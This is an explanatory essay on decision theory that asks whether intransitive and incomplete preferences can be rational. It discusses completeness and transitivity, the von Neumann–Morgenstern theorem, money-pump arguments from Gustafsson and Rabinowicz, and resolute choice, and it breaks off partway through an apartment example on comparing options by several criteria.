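# Intransitive and Incomplete Preferences: Whether They Can Be Rational and How to Repair Them

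## What does it mean for preferences to be complete and transitive?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its standard form, expected utility theory, requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the agent can rank any two options, counting ties as rankings. Transitivity, among other things, rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists usually take both requirements for granted, but philosophers dispute whether a reasonable person has to meet either.

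Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the axioms of expected utility theory, describes a candidate in 1955 to whom a university offers three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. A dean charges her $20 for each swap to a contract she prefers, so after three swaps she is back at A and $60 poorer. Her preferences are puzzling even without the dean, because each is easy to understand, yet whichever contract she signs, she prefers another.

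### The definitions

The basic notion is weak preference: an agent weakly prefers X to Y if it holds X to be at least as preferred as Y. For any two options one can ask whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y and whether it weakly prefers Y to X. The answers can combine in these ways:

- Only one of the two holds. The agent then has a strict preference, for X or for Y as the case may be.
- Both hold. The agent is indifferent.
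- Neither holds. The agent has a preferential gap.

An agent's preferences are complete if they have no preferential gaps. They are transitive if, whenever the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the agent also weakly prefers X to Z. The candidate weakly prefers A to B and B to C, so transitivity requires her to weakly prefer A to C. She violates this requirement because she strictly prefers C to A.

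Acyclicity is a weaker requirement than transitivity. It forbids only cycles, which are chains of strict preferences that return to their start. Transitivity implies acyclicity. If an agent with transitive preferences strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then by transitivity it weakly prefers X to Z. If it also weakly preferred Z to X, it would weakly prefer Z to Y, because it weakly prefers X to Y. That contradicts its strict preference for Y over Z, so it strictly prefers X to Z. Repeating this step shortens any chain of strict preferences to a single strict preference between its ends. If the chain were a cycle, the agent would strictly prefer an option to itself, which the definition of strict preference rules out. The definition also rules out cycles of two options, so every cycle has at least three.

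| Preferences over A, B and C | Complete? | Transitive? | Acyclic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | Yes | No | No |
| Acyclic failure: A over B, B over C, A and C indifferent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gap: A over C, with B in a preferential gap with each | No | Yes | Yes |

Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences, and this kind of failure is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and C, weakly prefers A to B, and strictly prefers B to C. Because it weakly prefers C to A and A to B, transitivity requires it to weakly prefer C to B, but it doesn't. An agent who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but strictly prefers C to A also violates transitivity without a cycle. An argument against cycles does not automatically apply to either agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*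 (2006) lists several weakenings of transitivity. One of them, quasi-transitivity, requires only that strict preference be transitive, and the second agent satisfies it.

A gap does not always violate transitivity, as the table shows. But an agent who prefers A to B and B to C, and has a gap between A and C, violates both completeness and transitivity.

The options, so far represented by letters, are what Gustafsson calls prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A sure prospect has only one possible outcome. The description has to include everything the agent cares about because people rarely want goods for their own sake. Someone choosing between a load of wood and a crate of bricks may want a fire or a shelter, and their preference depends on which they want.

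A souring of a prospect is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same; a sweetening is certainly better in one such respect. For example, contract A with $20 off the salary is a souring of contract A. Sourings help distinguish indifference from preferential gaps, which are otherwise hard to tell apart because both are symmetrical and in both cases the agent may take either option. Gustafsson points out that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory, replacing all their indifferences with gaps would make no practical difference.

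What separates them is how they respond to small changes. Take someone who strictly prefers neither an apple nor an orange. If she is indifferent, then a slightly bruised apple loses to the orange, since the bruise breaks the tie. If she has a preferential gap, the bruise may leave her just as unable to rank the two as before. Gustafsson makes this a matter of stipulation, and treats a supposed gap that any souring at all would break as indifference. (The same test, run with sweetenings, gives the small-improvement argument for the existence of gaps.)

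### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Completeness and transitivity are technically attractive because together they allow preferences to be represented by numbers. For any finite set of options, preferences are complete and transitive if and only if we can assign numbers so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it, and two options get equal numbers exactly when the agent is indifferent between them. The candidate's preferences can't be represented this way, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. Incomplete preferences can't be either, because one of any two real numbers is at least as great as the other, so any assignment would rank every pair of options.

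These numbers record only an order. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more out of preferences over lotteries, by adding two axioms to completeness and transitivity:

- Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some lottery between X and Z that it finds exactly as good as Y for sure.
- Independence: if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a lottery that yields X with some probability (above zero and below one) and Z otherwise to the same lottery with Y in place of X.

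Continuity makes it possible to measure distances between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, her preferences determine the utility of every other option.

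The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. So nobody can represent an agent with a cycle or a gap in its preferences as maximising expected utility. This does not show that the agent has made a mistake, because the theorem only identifies which preferences have a certain mathematical form. Someone can accept the whole proof and see no reason to have preferences of that form, so the case that rationality requires the axioms has to come from elsewhere. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not claim to have derived completeness from anything deeper. They ask the reader to accept "for the moment" the picture of an individual whose preferences are complete, in a passage reproduced in *Reasons and Means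 to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017).

### Three readings of "preference"

Whether completeness is plausible depends heavily on what a preference is, and ordinary speech does not settle that. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) observes that a question about someone's preferences may be a question about their choice, about their liking, or about their judgement of what is better. A person's answers to these questions can differ.

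One reading is that a preference is a disposition to choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states. If preferring contract A to contract C just means being disposed to sign A when both are available, and the candidate must sign one of them, then completeness holds automatically.

Most philosophers and decision theorists instead read preference as a comparative judgement that explains a choice but is distinct from it. On this reading, completeness is much harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* raises the question of whether an agent should be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many who hold the judgement view think that rationality governs the judgements a person has but does not require her to have one about every pair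 of options. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled without violating transitivity or any other rational requirement. An agent who prefers A to C but cannot rank B against either meets this requirement, since she could rank B above both, below both or in between. The candidate with the three contracts does not meet it, because her preferences already form a circle with no gaps to fill, and adding preferences cannot turn that circle into a ranking.

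Gustafsson proposes something between the two. For him, a preference is a disposition to mentally rank X and Y in a certain way if one were to compare them. Otherwise, he argues, completeness seems to require the impossible, a stored opinion on every possible pair of options. A pocket calculator doesn't store a list of all sums, only a fairly small procedure for working out whichever sum someone enters, and an agent could likewise have a procedure for ranking options as they come up. This is a good answer to the objection that completeness demands too much of a finite mind, but it does not show that the procedure always produces a ranking.

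The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes between kinds of incompleteness. Sometimes the agent has not thought about the matter, and reflection would lead to exactly one answer. This is a gap on the judgement reading but not on Gustafsson's, because the agent already has the disposition. Sometimes reflection could lead to any of several answers, and nothing yet determines which. And sometimes no amount of reflection would produce an answer. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This last kind is a gap on Gustafsson's reading too.

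The fact that an agent often has to choose something does very little to establish completeness, though it is commonly used to argue for it. Someone who must take one piece of fruit and takes the orange may have preferred it, may have been indifferent, or may have had no ranking and just picked. If "preference" means nothing more than choice, then completeness is true by definition for anyone who must choose. But it is then no longer a requirement that a person could fail to meet, and it tells us nothing about her judgements, which are what the doubts about completeness concerned.

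Counting an agent as indifferent whenever it would take either option can also make its preferences intransitive. Gustafsson considers someone who would take either a free trip to Austin or a free trip to Boston, and would still take either if the Boston trip cost $1. She prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. If we say she has a preferential gap between Austin and each Boston trip, her preferences are incomplete but transitive. If we count the same attitude as indifference, they are complete but intransitive, because she is indifferent between Austin and each Boston trip but not between the two Boston trips.

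Actual choices are also less steady than the shortcut requires. Cailloux and Destercke count a preference as real only if it persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context, and they think psychologists have shown that people's preferences are incomplete by that definition. In one study they cite, Tversky and colleagues (1988) described two programmes for a polluted beach, one that cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year and one that cleaned it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who had to choose between them, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Because the study compared two groups, it cannot show that any particular person lacked a ranking, and it could also be evidence that people have rankings which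 the method of asking distorts. But it does make it hard to infer a settled ranking from one forced choice. In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed a more discriminating test, which checks whether people will pay a small price to postpone the decision.

Donald Davidson argued in 1976 that transitivity is part of the meaning of "preferred to", as it is part of the meaning of "longer than". If length were not transitive, he reasoned, it would be unclear what measuring it with numbers could mean. He may be right, but the candidate still has three attitudes to three pairs of contracts, and refusing to call them preferences does not tell her which contract to sign. A related view is that betterness (one thing's being better than another, whatever anyone prefers) is transitive by its meaning. This does not settle the matter either, because people could hold inconsistent opinions about what is better,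 just as they can about lengths. The view would give us a reason to call such opinions mistaken, but it would not show that nobody holds them.

### Coherence and good reasons

Completeness and transitivity concern how an agent's attitudes fit together, not whether she has good reasons for them. A candidate who ranks the contracts A, B, C because she likes alphabetical order satisfies both conditions. The candidate with the cycle violates transitivity, even though she can cite prestige or pay, both sensible things to want from a job, as a reason for each of her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, one that assesses whether preferences cohere and sets aside which desires are appropriate.

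Expected utility theory does not represent an agent's reasons for a preference. A utility function can show that an agent ranks job A above job B and, given lotteries, by how much, but not that the agent did so because of A's prestige. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have built a more general framework in which preferences depend on the properties that an agent perceives in each option. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as a job's salary. Others concern the option's relation to the context of choice, or the context alone. Using this framework, one can specify which properties motivated the agent and restrict which of them count as legitimate grounds for a preference.

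The two standards can conflict. If the candidate reverses her preference for C over A, she becomes coherent, but the extra $1,000 that C pays is still a reason in its favour. Nor does having a good reason for each preference show that the three are rational together, because each reason bears on one pair and transitivity is a condition on all of them. Someone who wants to defend the cycle therefore has to justify holding all three preferences at once.

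## Does the money-pump argument show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

The example of the dean who collected $60 from the candidate derives from one that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the original, in which a department head charges a Mr. S. $25 each time he moves to a post he prefers. The story breaks off just after the department head thinks of one more move. Later writers called someone like Mr. S. a money pump, and many took the example to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

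To show that cyclic preferences are irrational, a money-pump argument has to show that an otherwise rational person with such preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew from the start which offers were coming. Showing that she would lose money is not enough, and the original money-pump story does not meet the stronger requirement.

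### How foresight stops the dean

Suppose, for simplicity, that the dean charges only once. The candidate holds contract A. The dean offers her C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and then A minus $20 in exchange for B. The series ends as soon as she refuses. She still prefers A minus $20 to B, because she already gives up $500 of salary for the extra prestige and another $20 is unlikely to change her mind. So if she judges each offer on its own merits, she accepts all three and has paid $20 to get back the contract she started with.

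If a person with cyclic preferences does not know what trades she will be offered, her loss is little evidence that she is irrational, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. If she does know, she can refuse the trades, as Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) quotes Schick's remark that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders."

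The candidate can plan her trades by backward induction, which means predicting her later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. She knows that she would trade B for A minus $20. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A minus $20, and she prefers to keep C. Since she would keep C and prefers it to A, she trades A for C, makes no further trades, signs the assistant professorship and pays nothing. Rabinowicz shows that the same holds for longer series of this kind. Someone who reasons backwards knows where her first trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that result to what she already has.

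Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight defeats the money pump, but in 1997 he found a version that it does not defeat. In this version, the dean repeats any offer the candidate refuses, until he has made three offers in all. She ends up with A if she accepts none, C if she accepts one, B if she accepts two, and A minus $20 if she accepts all three. She will accept the last offer whatever it is, because it is always for something she prefers to what she holds. Refusing an earlier offer would therefore only leave her one trade short of where she could have been, and she always prefers the result of one more trade, so she makes all three and pays $20 to end up with A again.

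This pump has its own weakness, which is that it requires the candidate to trust her future rationality even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Suppose she expects that she would irrationally stick with C if she accepted the first offer, but would end up with B if she refused it. She ought then to refuse, so the irrational behaviour she predicts would come only after a choice that was itself irrational. It is hard to see why rationality should require her to trust herself after she has already made a mistake.

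### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this weakness by changing the order of the offers. The candidate again holds A. The dean first offers her A minus $20, which amounts to inviting her to hand over $20 for nothing. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C for A. Any acceptance ends the series, and three refusals leave her with A for free. Her reasoning runs from the last offer to the first:

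| The dean offers | If she refuses, she ends up with | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| C | A | C |
| B | C | B |
| A minus $20 | B | A minus $20 |

So she pays at once, knowing everything the dean knows.

At every point, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the argument needs a much weaker assumption about self-trust. The candidate has to stay rational, and expect to stay rational, only as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose she could rationally refuse both A minus $20 and B. She would then still be rational when the dean offered C, and she would take it. But she would have known this when she refused B, and she prefers B to C, so refusing B was irrational. Now suppose only that she could rationally refuse A minus $20. She would still be rational when the dean offered B, and she would take it for the reason just given. But she prefers A minus $20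 to B, so refusing A minus $20 was also irrational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying is sensible for someone who expects that she would otherwise take B. They are responding to the worry that paying is irrational too, which would leave her with no rational option.

The dean can also make the loss as large as he likes, provided that each preference in the cycle still holds when the preferred option costs one cent more, at any price. He first offers A for $1,000,000.02, then B for $1,000,000.01, C for $1,000,000 and A for $999,999.99, and continues around the cycle, lowering the price by a cent each time. By the same reasoning, she pays the full amount at the start. Longer cycles need only one more offer for each additional option.

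In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Tom Dougherty tries to answer the appeal to foresight differently, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified case. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not find his argument quite satisfactory, and their own pump has the advantage that its assumptions are easy to inspect.

### What the argument assumes

It takes several premises to get from the candidate's payment to a verdict on her preferences. Gustafsson lists them in *Money-Pump Arguments*:

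- Backward induction, at least at points that she can reach without choosing irrationally.
- Decision-tree separability: what is rational at a choice point depends only on what she can still reach from it.
- A margin behind every strict preference: if she strictly prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that she still prefers to Y.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay, knowingly, for what she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
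- No rational luck: if some preferences would force a person to be irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

He also assumes that the series of offers is possible, which is doubtful when the preferences concern options nobody could ever choose between. This problem is related to the question of how finely to describe outcomes.

The premise about margins rules out the possibility that the candidate prefers A to B but never by enough to give up anything for it. The premise is false for someone who cares only about things that come in smallest units, such as coins. Gustafsson's answer is to impose a small chance of a loss on such a person instead of a small loss. The dean then gains only some of the time, but he still risks nothing. He also has to take something the candidate cares about, which need not be money, because someone who does not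 care about money makes no mistake in giving it away.

The no-luck premise extends the argument from people who meet the imaginary dean to everyone with cyclic preferences. The idea is that two people with the same preferences cannot differ in rationality merely because one of them met the dean. Most people will never meet anyone like him, and cyclic preferences can also have good effects, as Derek Parfit objected, but these facts would matter only if the argument claimed that cycles are harmful in practice. The premise is plausible, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the requirement that the imaginary situation forces the person to violate. If that requirement is too strict, there will be some situation in which people with perfectly innocent preferences violate it too.

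Unexploitability is more contentious than it looks. When the dean asks for $20, the candidate cannot keep A by refusing, because she would then take B. Some philosophers therefore deny that A is available to her in the relevant sense. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because their cyclic structure prevents her from getting A.

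Rabinowicz doubts that the loss proves even this much. He compares the person to a married couple with joint assets. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. An exploiter charges the wife a little to swap X for Y, then the husband to swap Y for Z, then the wife again to swap Z for X. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has acted irrationally, but together they have lost money. Rabinowicz thinks a person's decisions at different times can be related in the same way. He thinks it is desirable for them to fit together, but that each decision can only be judged rational or irrational as of the time the person makes it.

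The comparison fails, though, because the couple lose money by disagreeing, while the candidate's preferences stay the same throughout. When the dean makes his first offer, she already prefers that she take C over A if that choice arises. Since her earlier and later selves do not disagree, the loss must come from the preferences they share. Gustafsson makes much the same reply to Brian Hedden, who defended exploitable agents by pointing out that rational players in a prisoner's dilemma also end up with a result that is worse for both. Those players end up there only because they want different things.

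### Self-regulation

A person with cyclic preferences might try to protect herself by adopting a better rule for choosing. Gustafsson credits one such rule, self-regulation, to Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). Roughly, under this rule she compares the results of all the plans open to her and avoids, where she can, any choice that might lead to a result she would not have picked from all of them. She would not pick A minus $20 from a set of results that includes A, at least on one plausible rule for choosing among options in a cycle, so she refuses to pay.

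Gustafsson replies that self-regulation does not affect the argument for paying. The candidate can work out that refusing leads to B, and she still prefers A minus $20 to B. Ahmed responds that self-regulating people at least avoid exploitation, whether or not they can be shown to be irrational. That is an advantage, but the dispute is over whether their preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggests that a person should take her later choices as given and pick the option whose result she would have chosen from all the plans. Gustafsson thinks this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it is nearly the same rule as self-regulation.

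At this stage each side seems entitled to accuse the other of assuming its conclusion. Gustafsson's second pump helps here because self-regulation does not block it. The candidate holds a lottery ticket that gives her an equal chance of winning contract A, B or C. Before the draw, the dean offers to let her keep the ticket on condition that $20 is deducted from whichever contract she wins. If she refuses, he waits for the draw and then offers her the contract she prefers to the one she has won, with $40 deducted: C if she won A, A if she won B, and B if she won C.

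She would accept any of these later offers, so refusing to pay $20 now amounts to holding a ticket for the same three contracts, with the same probabilities, but ending up with $40 less. Paying $20 is clearly better. She would like to keep the original ticket for free, but she can't, given what she would choose later, and self-regulation forbids only results that she can avoid. She therefore pays for a ticket that she could have kept by refusing every offer.

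### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen responded by rejecting decision-tree separability, a position he developed at length in 1990. A resolute person adopts a plan and keeps to it even where she would have chosen otherwise without it. A resolute candidate decides at the outset to refuse all three offers, does so, and leaves with contract A and all her money.

A resolute chooser must be able to settle on a plan. McClennen assumes that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if none of its options is worth choosing from the whole set, and benign otherwise. In a vicious cycle, she has no plan to settle on and carry out.

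Even if the candidate's cycle is benign, at some point the dean will offer her contract C, which she prefers to A but plans to refuse. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what happens then, and argues that none of them shows that cyclic preferences can be rational.

She might refuse C while still preferring it. Gustafsson finds this irrational because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, so nothing is left to outweigh them. A defender could answer that the plan gets her something better than she would have had without it. That was a good reason to adopt the plan when the alternative was A minus $20, but the alternative is now C, which she prefers.

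On McClennen's account, as Rabinowicz describes it, adopting the plan changes how she evaluates her later options, so she comes to prefer A to C. This protects her money by changing her original preferences. If she has to give up part of the cycle to avoid paying, something seems to have been wrong with the cycle. The same answer applies to Paul Anand's 1993 objection that people must be free to revise their preferences. They are free to do so, but a person who does has learned the point of the money-pump argument.

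Perhaps adopting the plan doesn't change her preferences but makes her unable to deviate from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson replies that tying oneself to the mast is an additional option that the original series of offers did not include, and he says the same about revising one's preferences. If we include such an option, we can also make it so expensive that she would not take it. Rabinowicz rejects this way of treating resolute choice. He writes that a resolute agent is not a robot and that she decides again at each step whether to continue with the plan. He seems right about ordinary resolve. But if the candidate decides again when she sees contract C, we still have to explain why she would refuse it.

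A second-order preference, such as a wish to be the sort of person who sticks to plans, does not answer the money-pump argument. If the candidate has such a wish, her overall preferences should already include it. On the most modest account of sticking to plans, she keeps to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This does not help her, because she prefers C to keeping to her plan, but it could help people with preferential gaps.

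Rabinowicz's proposal lies between McClennen's view and backward induction. A "wise" chooser considers only the plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them. A candidate with enough self-control will then keep A, and one without it will pay. Rabinowicz does not think rationality requires self-control. This is probably a good description of how people differ. It is less useful as a defence of cycles, because the no-luck premise needs only one possible case in which a person with the cycle chooses sensibly at each step and still pays for what she already had.

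### Minding being pumped

On the remaining account of resoluteness, which is the most natural, the candidate may care about how she came to have a contract as well as which contract she has. She may value having kept to her plan, or hate paying for something she could have had for free. Two online posts, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* and *A confusion about preference orderings*, object that the argument assumes an agent's past trades do not affect what it now wants. If the candidate prefers "B, without having been a money pump" to "A minus $20, having been one", she refuses to pay and the Upfront Money Pump fails.

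Gustafsson thinks caring about such things for their own sake is irrational. A past decision to adopt a plan is not by itself a reason to stick to it. In the dean's original series, by the time the candidate can trade B for A minus $20, the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, and she gains nothing by considering it. In the Upfront Money Pump, there is no sunk cost yet when the dean asks for $20. But once she has refused to pay, nobody can pump her any more, so her usual preferences apply and she takes B. She knows this in advance, so she should regard A as already lost.

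This reply is weaker than the rest of the argument. It rules out caring about certain features of one's own history, which goes well beyond requiring that preferences fit together, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal theory. Many people hate being made a fool of, and it isn't obvious that they shouldn't. But without some limit on what may count as a difference between outcomes, any sequence of choices would be consistent. The argument therefore works best against people who care only about the contracts.

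### Does the argument prove too much?

Suppose the dean offers to add a dollar to the candidate's salary, then another dollar, and so on without end. She can stop whenever she likes and keep what she has gained, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all of it and pay a little extra. Since she prefers more money to less, it seems that she should accept each offer, but then she ends up worse off than when she started. Almost everyone prefers more money to less, and there is nothing wrong with that preference, so losing money in this way does not show that a person's preferences are irrational.

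Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require an agent with cyclic preferences to accept every offer. If it did, she could foresee that she would accept all the later offers, so accepting the first would leave her poorer than refusing it. She should then refuse the first offer, which contradicts the requirement to accept every one. He also uses a more cautious form of backward induction to argue that rationality cannot even permit her to accept every offer.

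It is harder to say what she should do, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is that she should walk away with A as it stands. If she planned to stop after, say, a thousand dollars, the plan would seem arbitrary to her once she had the money, and she would want to go on. But walking away at the start means forgoing a dollar she was sure to get. So Gustafsson has to hold that paying for what one could have kept is a sign of irrationality, but forgoing a sure gain is not.

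It is not clear that this distinction matters so much. In 2001 Rabinowicz described a series of offers in which someone with cyclic preferences ends up with A when she could have had A plus some extra money. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note, their Upfront Money Pump reverses that series, replacing the forgone benefit with a cost. The two look very similar to her, since in both she gets a worse version of A than she would have got by choosing differently. The difference is that she could have got the better version by accepting every trade in the 2001 series, but by refusing every offer in the Upfront Money Pump.

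A defender of the argument could instead confine the charge to finite series. In these, someone who ranks the contracts completely and transitively and reasons backwards always gets the best contract within her reach, while someone with cyclic preferences may not. This restriction seems better, but the no-luck premise covers every possible situation, so the defender would need a reason to exclude infinite series.

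### Is the loss the fault, or only a sign of it?

A similar argument about beliefs involves a bookmaker who sells a person a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which she is certain to lose money. David Lewis remarked that the point of such arguments is that a person open to a Dutch book holds contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not she ever loses money. He did not think the point was the risk of meeting a sneaky bookmaker, since there are few of them and one can always decline to do business.

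Rabinowicz has an example in which a person is open to a certain loss without holding irrational opinions. A woman expects that she may soon undergo a brainwashing that would make her too sceptical about some hypothesis. She thinks there is a one in five chance that her probability for the hypothesis will fall to 1/2, and that if it does, the hypothesis will really be 3/4 likely. A bookmaker now offers her:

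- for $1, a bet that pays $5 if her probability falls to 1/2;
- for $15, a bet that pays $20 if the hypothesis is true, with her money back if her probability does not fall to 1/2.

If her probability does fall to 1/2, the bookmaker then pays her $10 for her promise to pay him $20 if the hypothesis is true. She considers each bet fair when she takes it. But she loses $1 if her probability does not fall, and also if it does, because she then gains $4 on one bet and loses $5 on the others. Foreseeing this does not help her if the bookmaker will make the last offer whatever she does and adds a tiny reward for each bet. Yet her present opinions are well founded, so exploitability alone does not prove irrationality.

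Rabinowicz admits that one can resist the comparison, because the woman expects her judgement to deteriorate and someone with cyclic preferences does not. Her case still shows that a person can be exploitable without having made a mistake, and that when there is a mistake, we need to explain what it is.

In 2013 Gustafsson tried to give such an account without any trades. The candidate must choose one contract when all three are available. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, so her preferences can't guide her to a stable choice. Levy objects that preferences between pairs do not settle how to choose among three. The candidate prefers C to A when those are the only contracts available, but she need not regard C as better than A when B is available too. If she doesn't, she can take A without regret. Rabinowicz's benign cycles rely on the same possibility.

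Levy concludes that the version with trades and the version without them both fail. But he was writing before the Upfront Money Pump, which avoids his objection. The dean never makes the candidate choose among three contracts. Each offer is in effect a choice between two, and her preferences between pairs are enough to determine what she does. The argument therefore depends partly on the sequence of offers, which does more than illustrate a fault we could see without it. This means the argument is only as good as its assumptions about choice over time.

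A money pump also doesn't show whether a person has good grounds for her preferences. Rabinowicz points out that we assess an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences. If comparing jobs on prestige and pay did justify all three of the candidate's preferences together, one could reply to the dean's scheme that even justified preferences sometimes cost money.

### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

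Someone who cares only about the taste of her coffee may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she cannot taste the difference. She may still prefer three lumps to one because she can taste that difference. Her preferences are then intransitive but contain no cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump does not work on her as it stands.

Small payments can extend the argument by breaking the ties. She should prefer one lump for free to two lumps for a cent, since she can't taste the difference and would save a cent. For the same reason, she should prefer two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents. But she also prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, provided the taste is worth two cents to her. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies to them.

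This assumes that if she is indifferent between X and Y, she strictly prefers X to any souring of Y that is worse than Y. As Gustafsson admits, this assumption is a special case of transitivity, and someone who doubts transitivity may well doubt it too. The traveller with the trips to Austin and Boston violates it if we count her as indifferent, since a dollar's difference does not make her prefer one trip to the other. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and that his money pump against gaps also works against it.

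Gustafsson can assume less if the aim is only to show that strict preference is transitive. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. She will still prefer B to a slightly sweetened version of C. Gustafsson assumes only that the sweetening does not make C worse than A. The dean offers her A minus a small payment, then B, then sweetened C, then plain C. If she refuses them all, she gets A. At the last offer she might end up with either A or plain C. Sweetened C is at least as good as A and better than plain C, so she would take it when offered. But she prefers B to sweetened C, and A minus the payment to B, so she accepts the first offer and pays. This argument does not work on the coffee drinker, whose strict preferences are already transitive.

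Gustafsson has another method that covers both kinds of case. Let a person strictly prefer A to B, weakly prefer B to C, and weakly prefer C to A. Divide the possibilities into three events, each with some chance of happening, and consider these gambles:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

G1 gives her something better than G2 in event 1, and something at least as good in the other two. According to a dominance principle, a gamble is better if it is never worse and sometimes better, so she should prefer G1 to G2. Similarly, she should prefer G2 to G3 because of event 3, and G3 to G1 because of event 2. Her preferences among the gambles therefore form a cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump applies. The dominance principle is more attractive than the tie-breaking assumption because the usual counterexamples to transitivity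 are not counterexamples to dominance.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the principle but argues that it cannot always be applied in this way. He is responding to the version Gustafsson published in 2010. One problem is that the probabilities are the person's own, not the theorist's. If she is certain that event 1 will not happen, she has no reason to prefer G1 to G2, and the cycle of strict preferences disappears.

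Mongin's more serious objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. Suppose a climber is choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, and doesn't know how fit she will be. If she is in excellent shape, all three will be equally dull, and if she is in poor shape, they will be equally dreadful. Only if her fitness is fair does she prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso, and even then she is indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa. If the three events are her three levels of fitness, she has a strict preference in only one of them, so the gambles form no cycle. Mongin argues that using a roulette wheel instead does not help, because she is still uncertain about her fitness. He concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

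Gustafsson later defines a final outcome as covering everything the person cares about, which seems to meet the objection about preferences that vary with events. The climber's outcomes would have to be something like "Mont Blanc, in fair condition", and her preferences between outcomes described that fully should not change with the spin of a wheel. The gambles would then have to guarantee her fitness along with the climb. No real bookmaker could do this, but the argument only requires that such gambles be possible. The objection about probabilities is easier to meet, since the person only has to assign each event some probability, however small.

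Even so, neither tie-breaking payments nor the three gambles give a complete argument for transitivity. Both apply only to people who rank every pair of options, not to someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Gustafsson excludes such a person by assuming completeness, which he defends with a separate money pump. The argument against cycles does not need that assumption, so one can fully accept the argument and still think this person's preferences are reasonable.

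## Can comparing options on several criteria justify a cycle?

The money-pump argument concerns what a person with cyclic preferences would do, regardless of why she has them. Many defenders of cycles start instead from how cycles arise. They describe ways of comparing two options that look sensible but can produce a cycle when applied to each pair among three options. If such a method is rational, a defender can say that a rational person must sometimes accept a cycle and the losses it might cause.

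### Counting criteria

Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* retells an example of this kind from Johanna Thoma. She is choosing among three apartments she can afford, and she cares about their size, their view and the length of her commute.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| Lake | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
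| Brick wall | 100 m² | The wall next door | 30 minutes |

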